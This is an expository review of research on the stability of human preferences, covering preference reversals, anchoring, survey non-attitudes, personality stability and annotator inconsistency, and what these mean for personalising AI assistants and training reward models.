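Carelessness would not easily produce such a lopsided pattern. Participants were not indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 4, and the average rating was 3.10 for safe choices they later contradicted and 3.06 for safe choices they didn't.

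Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this. The relative size of the two bets' winnings affected only the prices people gave, and the difference between the possible losses affected only their choices.

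The effect survived many attempts to remove it. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments to address 13 possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

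People's preferences are also inconsistent outside gambling. Slovic describes a study in which 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet 75% put a higher price on the later payment. In another study, 67% of people choosing between two road-safety programmes preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives.

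People's choices still show some consistency. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked participants to choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money, then used those choices to estimate what the bet was worth to each person. Most participants varied somewhat from one repetition to the next, but these estimates mostly agreed with their choices between bets, and the few remaining reversals were small. When the same people stated a price directly, the usual strong reversals came back.

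Choices are therefore largely consistent with other choices, but much less consistent with prices. A user's past choices between two answers can be good evidence about the next such choice but a poor guide to how the user would score either answer out of ten. A system that combines clicks, star ratings and edits may detect inconsistencies that come from differences in how preferences are measured, even if the user hasn't changed.

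### Orderly valuations from an arbitrary start

Consistent choices can also have an arbitrary origin, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had reason to answer honestly.

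The digits had nothing to do with keyboards, but they strongly affected what students would pay for one. The fifth of students with the lowest digits offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. Yet more than 95% of students put similar products in the same order, valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

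Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices. If her range for an ordinary bottle of wine is $5 to $30, she might say yes or no to paying $25. If she says yes, she will also say yes to a better bottle at $25 and value both bottles above that price. Her later answers are consistent because she remembers the first one, which could easily have been no.

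Experience didn't remove the effect in a second experiment, in which 132 people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. All of them heard it first. Some then considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents for hearing it again, and others considered 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents.

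These results weaken the case for inferring a pre-existing preference from choices that satisfy the previous section's axioms. Someone who remembers all her choices and wants to be consistent will satisfy the axioms whether or not she had a preference at the start. If the programmer's assistant happened to start with a formal style and she accepted it, she might keep asking for formal answers for years because of that accident. The habit could still be worth serving, because habits make behaviour predictable, but how long it has lasted doesn't show that she would have chosen formal answers from a neutral start.

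The anchoring effect has replicated much less well than preference reversal. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects on the valuation of ordinary goods and none on lotteries, a study Collins highlights in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) also failed to produce the effect in a large sample. Anchors reliably shift estimates of facts, but *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results for preferences as inconsistent. The threefold differences among the business students are therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary valuations usually are. Orderly choices can have an arbitrary starting point, but it remains unclear how often they do.

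### Survey answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their party loyalties were fairly stable, but their answers on policy were not. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered at random.

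On some questions, people's answers agreed about as well four years apart as two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse concluded that the public contained two groups, one with a fixed opinion and a larger one answering more or less at random. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes. The clearest case was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a subject few people had much reason to think about.

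A little arithmetic shows how strong this conclusion is. Let $s$ be the share of people with a fixed opinion, and suppose that everyone else tosses a coin at each interview. The share of people who give the same answer twice is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If 65% give the same answer twice, $s$ is 30%, which would leave 70% of the public with no opinion on the question.

Christopher Achen disputed this reading in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He reanalysed the panel, assuming that everyone has an opinion but that vague questions measure it badly. Once he corrected for measurement error, the underlying opinions looked much more stable.

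The 65% also fits Achen's account. Suppose that everyone has a permanent opinion, the public is evenly divided, and each person gives the answer matching her opinion 77% of the time. Two of her answers then agree with probability $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 65%. If the answers are simply yes or no, a third interview doesn't distinguish the accounts, because both predict that about 47% of people will give the same answer all three times. Distinguishing them takes more repetitions. If people answered ten times without remembering their earlier answers, Converse's model predicts that 30% would give the same answer every time and the others would each say yes about half the time. Achen's predicts that almost everyone would favor one answer, giving it about eight times out of ten.

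When a user gives an assistant different answers to the same question, she may have no preference, or she may have one that the question measured poorly. Further questions are worth asking only in the second case.

### Preferences that wait for the right object

Most experiments on preference construction ask people to weigh one attribute against another, such as lives against money. Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had helped establish the constructive view, argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that this focus had led researchers to neglect inherent preferences. These are lasting dispositions to like or dislike something regardless of how a question describes it, and they can lie dormant until the person encounters the right object.

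The programmer may be unable to say how much extra she would pay for a medium pillow instead of a soft one, and her answer may depend on which other pillows are in the shop. After sleeping on the medium pillow for a week, she knows whether she likes it. The experiments show that she constructed her answer in the shop, but not that her liking for the pillow was also constructed. Someone who has never heard Brazilian choro music can likewise be disposed to enjoy it, and no past choice would reveal this.

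Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference Construction and Preference Stability* (2008) that preferences can be both constructed and stable. A person who constructs her answer from the same memories and values, using the same method, will reach the same answer each time. Stability therefore doesn't prove that a preference existed before the question was asked. In another reply, *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008), Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift argued that choices reflect both lasting tastes and the situation.

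Dormant preferences are hard to test because a researcher can always say someone had one after she turns out to like something. A fairer test would describe the same unfamiliar object to different people in different ways, let them use it for a while, and then compare how much they like it. If the descriptions no longer affect how much people like the object, their liking probably depends on the object and their own dispositions. If the descriptions still have an effect after long use, they helped form the preference. A system that predicts satisfaction after use can rely on inherent preferences in a way that a system predicting the first click can't.

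### What stays the same over years

Personality research offers the best evidence that people differ in lasting ways. Psychologists usually measure how lasting these differences are with a retest correlation, which compares people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second.

*The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that followed people over time. The average correlation between scores about seven years apart was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022), a larger meta-analysis, found that stability levels off earlier, in young adulthood. An adult who is more sociable than most people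 she knows will probably still be so in seven years.

Personality traits are much broader than the preferences an assistant needs to infer. A trait such as conscientiousness summarises behaviour across thousands of situations, which averages out much of the noise, but it may be a poor predictor of whether someone wants an example before or after a definition. Economic preferences are a closer comparison, because researchers can measure them by observing choices as well as by asking people about themselves.

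How stable people's attitudes to risk appear depends heavily on how researchers measure them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of the Temporal Stability and Convergent Validity of Risk Preference Measures* (Bagaïni et al., 2025) combined data on 358 measures from more than half a million people. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, and their reports of how often they do risky things, were more stable than their behaviour in tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The measures also agreed poorly with each other, so it isn't clear that they all measure the same preference.

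Choices between money now and money later give higher test-retest correlations than most behavioural tasks. *One-Year Temporal Stability of Delay-Discount Rates* (Kirby, 2009) reported correlations of 0.77 after five weeks, 0.71 after a year and 0.63 after 57 weeks. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 probably reflects differences between samples more than change over the extra five weeks. The samples were small, but a preference for waiting can evidently last a year.

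Generosity is also somewhat stable over time. *Social Preferences Are Stable Over Long Periods of Time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2014) tracked what people in rural Vietnam contributed between 2005 and 2011, both in money and labour for a real bridge and in an experimental game. People who gave more on one occasion tended to give more on the others, despite large differences in the setting. This is better evidence of a lasting preference than people repeating their answer to the same question, because memory of an earlier answer can't easily explain it.

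### Why a correlation can mislead

A retest correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it can be high even when everyone's preferences have changed. Suppose three users score 2, 4 and 6 on a scale of how much they like short answers, and 4, 6 and 8 a year later. The correlation is 1, but a profile that stores last year's scores is wrong about all three. Something similar happens with risk. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen et al., 2017) found that people's willingness to take risks declines steadily until about age 65, so a person can become more cautious every decade and still be more willing to take risks than most people her age.

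An assistant mainly needs to know the absolute level of a user's preference, such as how long an answer the programmer wants. Knowing that the programmer likes shorter answers than most people isn't enough to choose a length if everyone's taste has shifted. But a shift that everyone shares is relatively easy to correct, since the system can learn it from other users.

A steady average can conceal changes in individuals' preferences. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, found that the overall pattern of people's choices between earlier and later payments was the same after a year, although some individuals' choices had changed. Similarly, if users' average preference for short responses stays the same from month to month, a company can't tell from that average whether any particular user's preference is stable.

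Low correlations are ambiguous too. A simple curve, of a kind that Anusic and Schimmack (2016) fitted to measures of personality and well-being, separates some of the possible causes:

$$r(t) = \rho\,\big[k + (1-k)\,a^t\big]$$

Here $r(t)$ is the correlation between scores $t$ years apart, and $\rho$ is the measure's reliability, meaning the correlation if people answered again before anything about them could change. A share $k$ of the differences between people that the measure captures is permanent. The rest fades, with a fraction $a$ of it surviving each year.

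For example, a good questionnaire and a short, noisy task could both measure the same preference, with $k = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$.

| | Reliability | Correlation after 1 year | Correlation after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Short task | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The task's correlations are half as high as the other measure's, although both measure the same preference. Most of the shortfall comes from the task, so the 0.32 alone could make people seem to change much more in a year than they do. Retesting after a few days would show this, because noise lowers the correlation immediately, while change lowers it gradually. Retesting at different intervals still can't separate noise from non-attitudes, because people who have no preference and answer at random also lower the correlation immediately, and by the same amount at every interval.

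A correlation also depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone has the same stable preference, a little noise is enough to change their ranking and make the correlation low, even though nobody's preference has changed. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018), in *The Reliability Paradox*, showed that some well-established laboratory tasks distinguish poorly between individuals for this reason. This may partly explain why risk questionnaires give higher correlations than risk tasks. The questionnaires may also overstate stability, because people can keep describing themselves the same way while their behaviour changes.

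### Conditions that favour stability

Preferences are more likely to be stable when the options are familiar. Slovic says we should not expect people to have stable preferences when they value environmental improvements, since few have ever bought cleaner air. In Converse's panel, party loyalty, which people can express at every election, was much more stable than opinions on policies they rarely discussed. But familiarity helps with some judgements more than others. The business students knew what a keyboard was and could rank it against a trackball, but had little idea what to pay for it.

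Experience with a good should help stabilize preferences because, as Simonson argues, a person who has used something no longer has to imagine whether she will like it. But in the noise experiment, people who had heard the noise several times still asked for payments that depended on an arbitrary number. In the markets that eliminated preference reversals, participants experienced both the bets and the costs of their own inconsistency. An assistant's user gets such feedback if she soon finds that an answer was too short to be useful, but perhaps not if a bad explanation only causes trouble in an exam three months later.

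Concrete options leave less to interpretation. "Should explanations be thorough?" is as open to interpretation as the vague questions that Achen blamed for unstable answers, but a programmer shown two explanations of the same verb has something definite to compare. A choice is also easier to repeat when it involves few trade-offs. Almost everyone preferred the better wine because the ordinary one's only advantage was its price. With the road-safety programmes, people had to weigh lives against money, and which programme they preferred depended on how the researchers asked.

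These conditions come from separate experiments, so their relative importance is uncertain, but they suggest which parts of the programmer's history are most reliable. She reads short coding answers every day, notices at once when one leaves out something she needs, and loses little by asking for more. Her preference for them is a good candidate for a lasting profile entry. Suppose she once chose between two year-long Portuguese courses that differed in price, pace, grammar and time spent speaking. She had taken neither, and a different layout of the comparison might have changed her mind. An assistant planning her next course would do better to let her try a lesson from each course than to rely on that choice.

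## Asking the same person to judge the same AI answer twice

People should be fairly consistent when choosing between two AI answers, because the choice is concrete and often concerns a familiar task. Researchers can test this directly by showing someone the same two answers again some days later. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated questions to which a person responds the same way both times. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that researchers in language processing rarely report test-retest agreement, although they often measure how well different people agree.

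Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, studied this question earlier. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) examined the noise in users' ratings. In *Rate it again*, from the same year, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues described users as inconsistent enough to make a system's predictions less accurate. When they asked users to rate items again and used the new ratings to clean the data, the predictions became much more accurate. Since nobody will re-rate everything, they also studied the gains from repeating only some of the ratings.

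*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users on a commercial film site, treats inconsistent ratings as a limit on how accurate predictions can be. The "magic barrier" is the lowest error that any algorithm can be expected to reach. Suppose half of all repeat ratings match the first and half differ by one star. The average squared difference is then 0.5, and if the two ratings contain independent noise of equal size, each contributes 0.25. Even a system that knew everyone's taste exactly would have a typical error of half a star, the square root of 0.25.

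### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest on AI answers. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, along with facts about their lives. For each query, a language model wrote one answer using those facts and one without them. Participants said whether one answer was much better or slightly better, or whether the two were about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

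| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the 75 judgements as independent, although one or two erratic people among the ten could move the result considerably. Strong preferences were more repeatable than slight ones, as one would expect, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

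The other 32% included ties as well as reversals, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were as common in the retest, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches, and only 10 or 11 people would have reversed their choice. But the researchers had chosen pairs whose answers differed substantially, so agreement on ordinary pairs could be lower.

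Two other studies from 2026 suggest that repeatability depends on what people are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They were highly consistent with themselves but agreed only modestly with each other (0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Personalisation needs people to be consistent with themselves and to differ from one another, as these raters did, but they were judging similarity rather than stating a preference.

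In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the work five weeks to ten months later. On a similar scale, the expert's agreement with their earlier work was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on the labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference. A study of one person reading ancient myths is weak evidence about AI users, but the result fits the idea that interpretation is harder to repeat than simpler judgements.

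### How well a perfect model could predict

Inconsistency limits the accuracy of a reward model in the same way as it limits a film recommender. Suppose a person has a settled preference between two answers, and each judgement independently departs from it with probability $e$. Two judgements agree if neither departs from the preference or if both do, so the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

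An agreement rate of 68% gives $e = 0.2$, so a model that predicted the person's settled preference perfectly would match only 80% of her single judgements. The retest leaves the agreement rate uncertain, and a rate anywhere from 57% to 78% would put this ceiling between about 69% and 87%.

The calculation assumes that the person has a preference about every pair, that it stays the same for three days, and that her first answer doesn't influence her second. It also ignores ties and assumes that $e$ is the same for every pair and every person. This last assumption strongly affects the ceiling on a model's accuracy. Under a mixture like Converse's, with firm preferences on 36% of pairs and random answers on the other 64%, agreement would still be 68%, but even a perfect model could match only 68% of single judgements. Less extreme mixtures give ceilings between 68% and 80%.

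If other assumptions fail, the true ceiling could be lower or higher. It is lower if participants remembered their first answers, because that would have inflated agreement. If many of the mismatches were ties, the ceiling for choices between the two answers is higher. With ties as common as in the main study, agreement on the remaining pairs would be about 83% and the ceiling about 91%. A system with information about why someone judged differently on the two days, perhaps her mood or the task she was doing, could also exceed a ceiling based only on her settled preference.

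This affects how to read the main result of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% agreement in the retest. If all strong preferences are equally noisy, the highest achievable accuracy is about 85%, and the model could still improve by 12 points. If some are firm and the rest are random choices, the maximum is 73.9%, and the model has almost reached it. As with Converse's and Achen's accounts, only many more repetitions could distinguish these cases.

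### Four kinds of recorded judgement

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) classifies judgements as non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences or measurement artefacts, which arise when someone misreads an answer or misunderstands the task. The paper applies this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

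| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the people doing it |
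| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of cases selected for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all PRISM ratings, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. Each pair compares one person's ratings on nearly identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers. The 20% is therefore not a retest rate, since someone who gives different scores to two different answers may be consistent.

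The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what people could plausibly care about. They treated generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as a sign of a non-attitude, so it is unsurprising that all 18 generic cases ended up in that category. But users may have had reasons for some of those scores. PRISM users rate answers during a conversation, and a polite "You're welcome" might deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

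Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks that could provide better data for such classifications. Researchers can ask the same question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a person's judgements on related items. Inconsistency over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order suggests careless answering. A mismatch between judgements on related items could mean either a non-attitude or a real but unsettled view. None of these checks would identify a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" when the researchers meant "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

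The researchers tried the second check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One of the researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The rate of differences of more than 30 points ranged from 5% for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor prompts.

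When people are asked to explain a recorded choice instead of choosing again, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the choice was firm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether 50 people would notice when the page asking them to explain their choice showed the AI answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised features of the answer they had rejected. This doesn't prove that they had no preference, because they may have forgotten the wording or trusted the website, and some of their explanations still fitted the original choice.

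### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

The people who judge answers to produce training data are usually called annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Both figures depend on how they measured inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

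$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings chosen at random}}$$

This ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether the person changes their mind about one prompt. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because she thinks they range from trivial to serious. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 800, the first has a ratio of about 0.01 and the second has a ratio of 1. The second counts as far less consistent, but she might give the same ratings again next month.

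Annotators who were less consistent by this measure rated prompts as less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive ratings. It could also mean that stricter people see less difference between prompts on a theme they consider dangerous.

The 13.2-point gap is between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, if both halves gave the same number of ratings. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Some verdicts would probably change after removing any half of the annotators, so a useful comparison would remove a random half. The results show that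 a majority vote of five annotators can depend heavily on who is in the pool, but not that filtering makes the verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

### When averaging recovers a preference

People usually defend noisy judgements by arguing that errors cancel out over many of them, which is often true for groups. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.966 for unlabelled adverts and 0.975 for labelled ones, where 1 means perfect reproducibility. A group's preference can be this reproducible even if many of its members would change their answers on a retest.

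A personal profile has to rely mainly on one person's judgements. If she has a preference and each judgement independently departs from it 20% of the time, the majority of three judgements matches her preference about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. In practice, a system would combine her choices on many answers that involve the same quality, such as brevity, instead of asking her the same question five times.

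Averaging can also work for constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a system can reasonably learn. But the average has to cover a realistic range of contexts. The PluriHarms prompts show how averaging can fail. When people rated two versions of a question about security research, 22% gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences went in both directions. On the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording pushed many people in the same direction, so adding more people wouldn't remove the effect.

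Whether more ratings help with measurement artefacts depends on the mistake. Lapses of attention cancel out over many ratings if they are random, but someone who has misunderstood the scale will make the same error every time, so more of her ratings would only make the wrong result look more certain.

When a user has a non-attitude, averaging their answers can't recover a preference. At best, the average approaches an even split, from which the system can infer that either answer will do, but this takes more data than a short history provides. After 15 questions, about one in eight users who choose entirely at random will have favoured the same side at least 11 times, and a system could easily record this as a preference. More data doesn't help when something other than chance decides the answers, as when the programmer chose verb tables by their position on the screen.

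## How much the same person varies across settings and over time

People's behaviour varies for many more reasons in ordinary use than in a retest, which repeats the same question, because the task, setting and date all change from one request to the next. Psychologists have studied this variation for decades by recording what people do in everyday life. Their results explain how someone can have a stable personality and still be hard to predict on a given occasion.

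### Stable averages, changeable moments

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict behaviour from personality traits and found that the correlation between a trait and what people did in a particular situation rarely exceeded about 0.3. His critique set off a long debate about whether lasting traits or circumstances matter more (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, 2026).

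In William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), participants reported several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they had been behaving. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait in that time, and might be talkative at lunch and silent by mid-afternoon. Yet people's averages were extremely stable. Those who were more sociable than others in one half of their reports were almost always more sociable in the other half. In later studies by Fleeson and Gallagher, described in *How Stable, Really?*, personality questionnaires predicted people's average behaviour even though individuals varied more from moment to moment than they differed from each other.

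The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if people differ but each person never varies. Bauditz and colleagues cite values of 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary levels of the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* followed more than 900 people for six days and found values from 0.16 for extraversion to 0.26 for neuroticism and agreeableness. Wording may explain part of that range, since people can easily move between "quiet" and "talkative" within an hour but are less likely to move between "distrustful" and "trusting".

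Personality questionnaires give the much higher retest correlations described earlier because respondents report what they are usually like, and those answers already average over many occasions.

### Trait, state and error

An intraclass correlation of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation to explain. Some of it is real change in the person and some is bad measurement. Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, separates the two. It divides a person's score $Y_{it}$ on measure $i$ at time $t$ into three parts:

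$$Y_{it} = \xi_{it} + \zeta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The trait $\xi_{it}$ is the score one would expect from knowing only who the person is. Adding $\zeta_{it}$ gives the score one would expect from knowing the person's situation as well, and this sum is the person's state. The error $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the gap between the state and the recorded score. *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* defines the matching shares of variance:

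$$\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\zeta)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}_{\text{occasion-specificity}} = \text{reliability}$$

Separating $\zeta$ from $\varepsilon$ requires at least two measurements per occasion, because measurements from the same occasion share a state but not their errors. Suppose an assistant asks each user two equivalent questions per session about how much detail they want. If answers from the same session correlate at 0.70 and answers from different sessions correlate at 0.27, the trait accounts for 27% of the variation, the state for another 43%, and error for the remaining 30%. This assumes that users don't repeat their first answer just to seem consistent.

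The difference matters because a system can respond to a user's state. It could use information about the session to predict the 43%, but it can't predict random error.

### The Chameleon study

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to online writing in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each from a different community. The posts date from 2006 to 2016 and have a median length of 186 words.

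The researchers scored every post on 26 psychological scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. One method extracted features from the text by counting words from emotional and social dictionaries, and the other used GPT-4o to pick out psychological patterns. In both cases, GPT-4o then used these features to fill in the questionnaires as if it were the post's author.

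The mean intraclass correlation was 0.26 for the dictionary method and 0.28 for the other method. Harry and colleagues conclude that 72 to 74% of the variation is state and 26 to 28% is trait. But they had one post per user in each community, so their "state" share also includes all the measurement error, as their formula shows.

The trait share has a problem too. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that it is inflated because the variance of users' averages includes sampling error. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every score were pure noise with a variance of 1. The average of three such scores would still differ between users, with a variance of 1/3, and the apparent trait share would be

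$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 25\%$$

The reported 26 to 28% is barely above what random numbers would give. Removing the sampling error reduces 26% to about 2% and 28% to about 5%. In a later paper, *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) made this correction for the Big Five scores from the dictionary method and found a mean of 1.3%.

Harry and colleagues call their original estimate conservative because the share of variation within each person may be even higher than 74%. They are right that it may be higher, but a trait share near 1% also suggests that the scores are poor, since self-reports of behaviour give trait shares of 16 to 33% and personality is unlikely to almost disappear on Reddit.

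The two methods also agreed poorly, with scores for the same scale on the same post correlating at only 0.06 on average. If both methods measured the same thing with independent errors, only 6% of the variation in either method's scores would be real, and that 6% would include both stable traits and temporary states.

Harry and colleagues give several replies to the charge that their result is noise:

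- **The 26 scales gave similar values.** They argue that noise would vary more. But random scores from 1,667 users would give values packed closely around 0.25.
- **The two methods gave similar values.** Any method that produced pure noise would also give 0.25.
- **The methods agree on the shape of a profile.** A post's 26 scores from one method correlated at 0.71 on average with its 26 scores from the other. The published formula appears to use raw scores, though, and most posts may share a shape. In four of the paper's six example profiles, willingness to take ethical risks is at the minimum. Comparing each post with a different person's post would show how much of the 0.71 is specific to the post.
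- **Communities differ as expected.** Both methods found more neuroticism in posts about depression and suicide, and more concern with security and achievement in posts about personal finance.

The last reply is the strongest, because random scores would not match five predictions under two methods. It shows that some of the variation between settings is real, but not how much. Only 221 of the 5,001 posts came from the three communities in those predictions. When the researchers subtracted each community's average from its posts, the mean intraclass correlation fell from 0.273 to 0.266. If typical differences between communities explained much of the variation within users, removing them should have raised the correlation.

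Harry and colleagues also measured how people's psychology shows in their writing, not what they want from an AI answer. Someone may sound anxious in one forum and confident in another but still prefer short answers in both. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much preferences change, and its 74% figure doesn't estimate the share of a user's preferences that depends on context.

### An accurate profile and the next request

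An intraclass correlation of 0.27 is too high for the Reddit scores but within the range for self-reported behaviour. It illustrates how an accurate profile can still be a poor guide to the present occasion.

If $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the average of $n$ observations of a person has a reliability of

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.27$ and ten posts, $R_{10}$ is about 0.79. Most of the differences between users' ten-post averages therefore reflect lasting differences between the users, and a profile built from ten posts would match another ten posts from the same user fairly well. But the trait accounts for only 27% of the variation in single posts, so even a perfect profile can't explain more than that in the next post. A profile built from ten posts explains $0.79 \times 0.27$, or about 21%.

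| Observations in the profile | Reliability | Variation explained in the next observation | Variation explained in the average of the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 7% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 21% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 26% | 77% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 27% | 79% |

For example, suppose the answer lengths that users want have a standard deviation of 100 words across all people and occasions. A system that gives everyone the overall average length will typically miss by 100 words, while one that gives each user their own exact average will typically miss by 85.

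For predicting the next request, going from ten observations to a hundred adds only five percentage points. The results in the last column are much more encouraging, so a profile is better suited to choices that cover many occasions, such as the default length of answers or the level of a course, than to any single answer.

With the corrected Reddit figure of 0.013, a profile would need about 280 posts to reach a reliability of 0.79, and even a perfect profile would explain only about 1% of the variation in the next post.

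### Patterns specific to a person and a setting

The 73% that a perfect average misses is not all unpredictable. Some of it comes from settings that affect everyone alike, and some from the way a particular person responds to a particular setting. Harry and Feng isolate the personal response by subtracting the person's average and the setting's average from what she did, then adding back the overall average:

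$$R_{p,c} = Y_{p,c} - \bar{Y}_{p} - \bar{Y}_{c} + \bar{Y}$$

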